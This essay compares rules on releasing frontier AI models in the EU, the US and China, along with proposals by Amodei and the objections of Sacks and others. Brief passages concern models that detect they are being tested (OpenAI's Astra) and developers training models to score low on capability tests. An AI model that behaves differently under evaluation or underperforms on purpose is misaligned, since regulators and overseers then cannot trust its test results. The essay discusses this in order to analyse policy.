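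A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act sorts these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had extra duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out. They must test the models, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also notify the Commission.

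A provider can do all this without predicting every task, which partly answers Khlaaf's objection. But the Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

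The code has less legal weight than an official technical standard. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but following the code creates no such presumption. As with the companies' own safety policies, the company still chooses the limit, but under the code the Commission can investigate and impose fines.

The Act also has gaps before release, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses only internally can still count as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A company that uses an unreleased model only to help build its successor may therefore fall outside the Act. Once the company sells a model with systemic risk, it must also address risks from that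 model's development, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, such as an army's targeting aid.

### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company building a hiring tool needs to know what to measure and what result is good enough. European standards bodies were supposed to define both before the duties began.

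They did not finish in time. The European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives this as a reason for postponing the duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The first duties would have begun less than a week after that.

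The postponement can be defended. The European Commission argued that introducing the Act in stages allowed it to learn from the first rules before applying the rest. Without standards, the provider of a face-recognition system would have needed certification from a notified body, an outside assessor. But countries were also late in setting up the system for approving these assessors, so some providers might have had a legal duty with nobody available to certify that they had met it. Rushing can also produce a poor standard, like the overly strict American rule on emergency cooling.

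Critics can reply that the delay allows another 16 months of use without the requirements, and its effects will last longer. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same design to new employers in 2030 without ever completing a conformity assessment. Of these systems, only those intended for public authorities must eventually comply, by August 2030.

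Exempting systems released before the deadline gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, ordered expensive changes to reactors that were already running. Software changes more often than reactors do, so design changes may end the exemption for many systems within a few years.

European laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety still apply to high-risk systems in the meantime. But the amendment also delayed duties that don't depend on the missing standards, such as an employer's duties to tell workers that it is using a high-risk system and to give someone the authority to overrule it. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law fixes the dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards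 are late again.

### Reporting and disclosure in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous ability.

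Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Until officials wrote a more detailed definition, this duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It began when a company planned such a model, well before release, but the company did not need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order that imposed this duty on 20 January 2025. The federal government lost a source of early information, but the conditions for release did not change.

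States then wrote their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law sets no limit on the risk a model may pose, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following the framework it published.

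This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, though a company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. It can also promise less in the legal document than it does elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

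New York's RAISE Act is an example of a condition on release becoming a disclosure requirement during negotiations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped this prohibition and was closer to California's law. The New York law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

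At federal level, the main measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
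- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers training as well as release, so it nominally applies earlier in development than California's release reports, but it creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

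Several bills would do more. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to take part in a federal testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026 House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private assessors instead. These assessors, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the biggest developers' frameworks keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when a company uses a model internally. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

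The FRONTIER Act's private assessors could become scarce. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuseonx compares them to bridge inspectors and says that if only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban. The bill would have GAO, the federal auditor, check every year whether there are enough assessors.

### China's checks before release

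China's 2023 rules require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable for it to pass.

Western rules mostly lack checkable requirements like this one, but much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. A model could pass the test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

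China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In September, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel might help them respond to an accident, but it does not restrict what either country's companies release.

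| Rule | What a company needs before release | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | A conformity assessment, usually its own | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Tests, measures to reduce risk and notice to the Commission | Binding since August 2025, but no approval needed |
| US executive order of 2023 | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Disclosure only, revoked in January 2025 |
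| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and a report by the day of release | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents | Mainly disclosure, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | Voluntary |
| China, public generative AI services | A security assessment and registration | Binding |

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objections

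Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported disclosure before he supported binding conditions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains this partly through Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous, but nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks, while transparency laws could provide evidence for better rules later.

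By June he thought Claude Mythos Preview had provided enough evidence. He proposed rules modelled on aviation regulation, under which outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

His November proposals would apply earlier in a model's life. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could stop either activity. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, makes much the same argument as METR about dangers that arise before release, and calls on governments to define which systems are too risky to develop.

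Amodei also proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The company would lose the equivalent of 12 to 18 days' work if the new model made research 20 per cent faster, and 60 to 90 days' work if it doubled the speed. It would therefore lose the most work when progress is speeding up most, which is also when testers most need time.

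After the wait, the agency could still block models that exceeded certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose figures for those thresholds, so a legislature could adopt his plan and still have no numerical standard for deciding which models to block.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). He means that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. In August he had called a similar idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

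Sacks does not object to companies slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and do so. He argued that the two companies are so far in front that they need nobody's permission, and that lawsuits and customers already punish unsafe products.

His warning about queues is serious, and Europe's shortage of standards and assessors supports it. Legislators could reduce the problem by giving the regulator a deadline and enough staff. Amodei's plan would also exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. But a rival that outgrew the exemption would have to find an assessor too.

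Liability, Sacks's alternative, is more promising for ordinary faults than for the largest risks. A company has a reason to prevent harm that it will have to pay for, but a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns, and victims might never trace it to one model. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU's stricter product liability rules start on 9 December. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit merely by showing that it had obeyed the regulations.

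Sacks also tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but rejects suspending antitrust law for them. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so without some exemption each company might have to slow down alone.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and outside audits but notes that the leading companies already test their models. He wants Anthropic to explain how a bad test result could force a company to act.

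### Can a government write the rules too early?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht welcomed the vote but argued that nobody yet knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. The EU first drafted rules for AI systems with particular uses. When general-purpose models became the centre of the field, legislators added duties based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which made training compute a poorer measure of what a model could do.

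Leicht thinks California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the same trouble with its computing thresholds. The European Commission is now reviewing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which supports his view.

Leicht considers two ways round the problem. The first is to choose rules that suit any kind of AI, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which he favours but thinks are too modest for the largest risks. The second is to pass a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level of ability. He doubts that anyone can define the trigger well. A panel of experts would leave companies unsure when the law applied, while a specific test would let developers train a model to score low. Legislators also get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

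His objection also applies to Amodei's capability thresholds, and OpenAI's Astra makes it more serious because that model could often detect that it was being tested. But the history of the AI Act is a weaker argument for waiting than it may seem, because the part that became outdated was the method of deciding which models to cover. A requirement to test whether powerful models can help with biological weapons remains useful when training methods change, provided that officials can update the list of covered models.

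In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments prepare to regulate before deciding exactly what to require. A government would hire experts, learn to test models, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and write definitions that officials can revise without a new law. It would also help developers secure their models' weights. They argue that such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably be too late. The public would pay for some capacity the government might never use, but companies would face few restrictions in the meantime.

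This approach would have helped with the EU's main difficulty, which was setting dates for the duties before the people writing the standards and assessing the systems were ready. It also fits the economic models in which waiting is valuable only if the decision maker learns something. But Winter and Bullock probably understate the burden on companies. Their list includes mandatory government testing before deployment, which could delay a release even if the government had no power to block it.

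A government with good information and skilled testers still has to decide when to act. Without measurable thresholds, Congress has kept extending the learning period for private spaceflight. The same could happen with AI unless legislators set a date for a decision or state what evidence would lead them to impose binding requirements. That evidence could include security incidents and employee reports as well as test scores. Developers would find this combination harder to manipulate than a single test, but officials would have more room to disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient.
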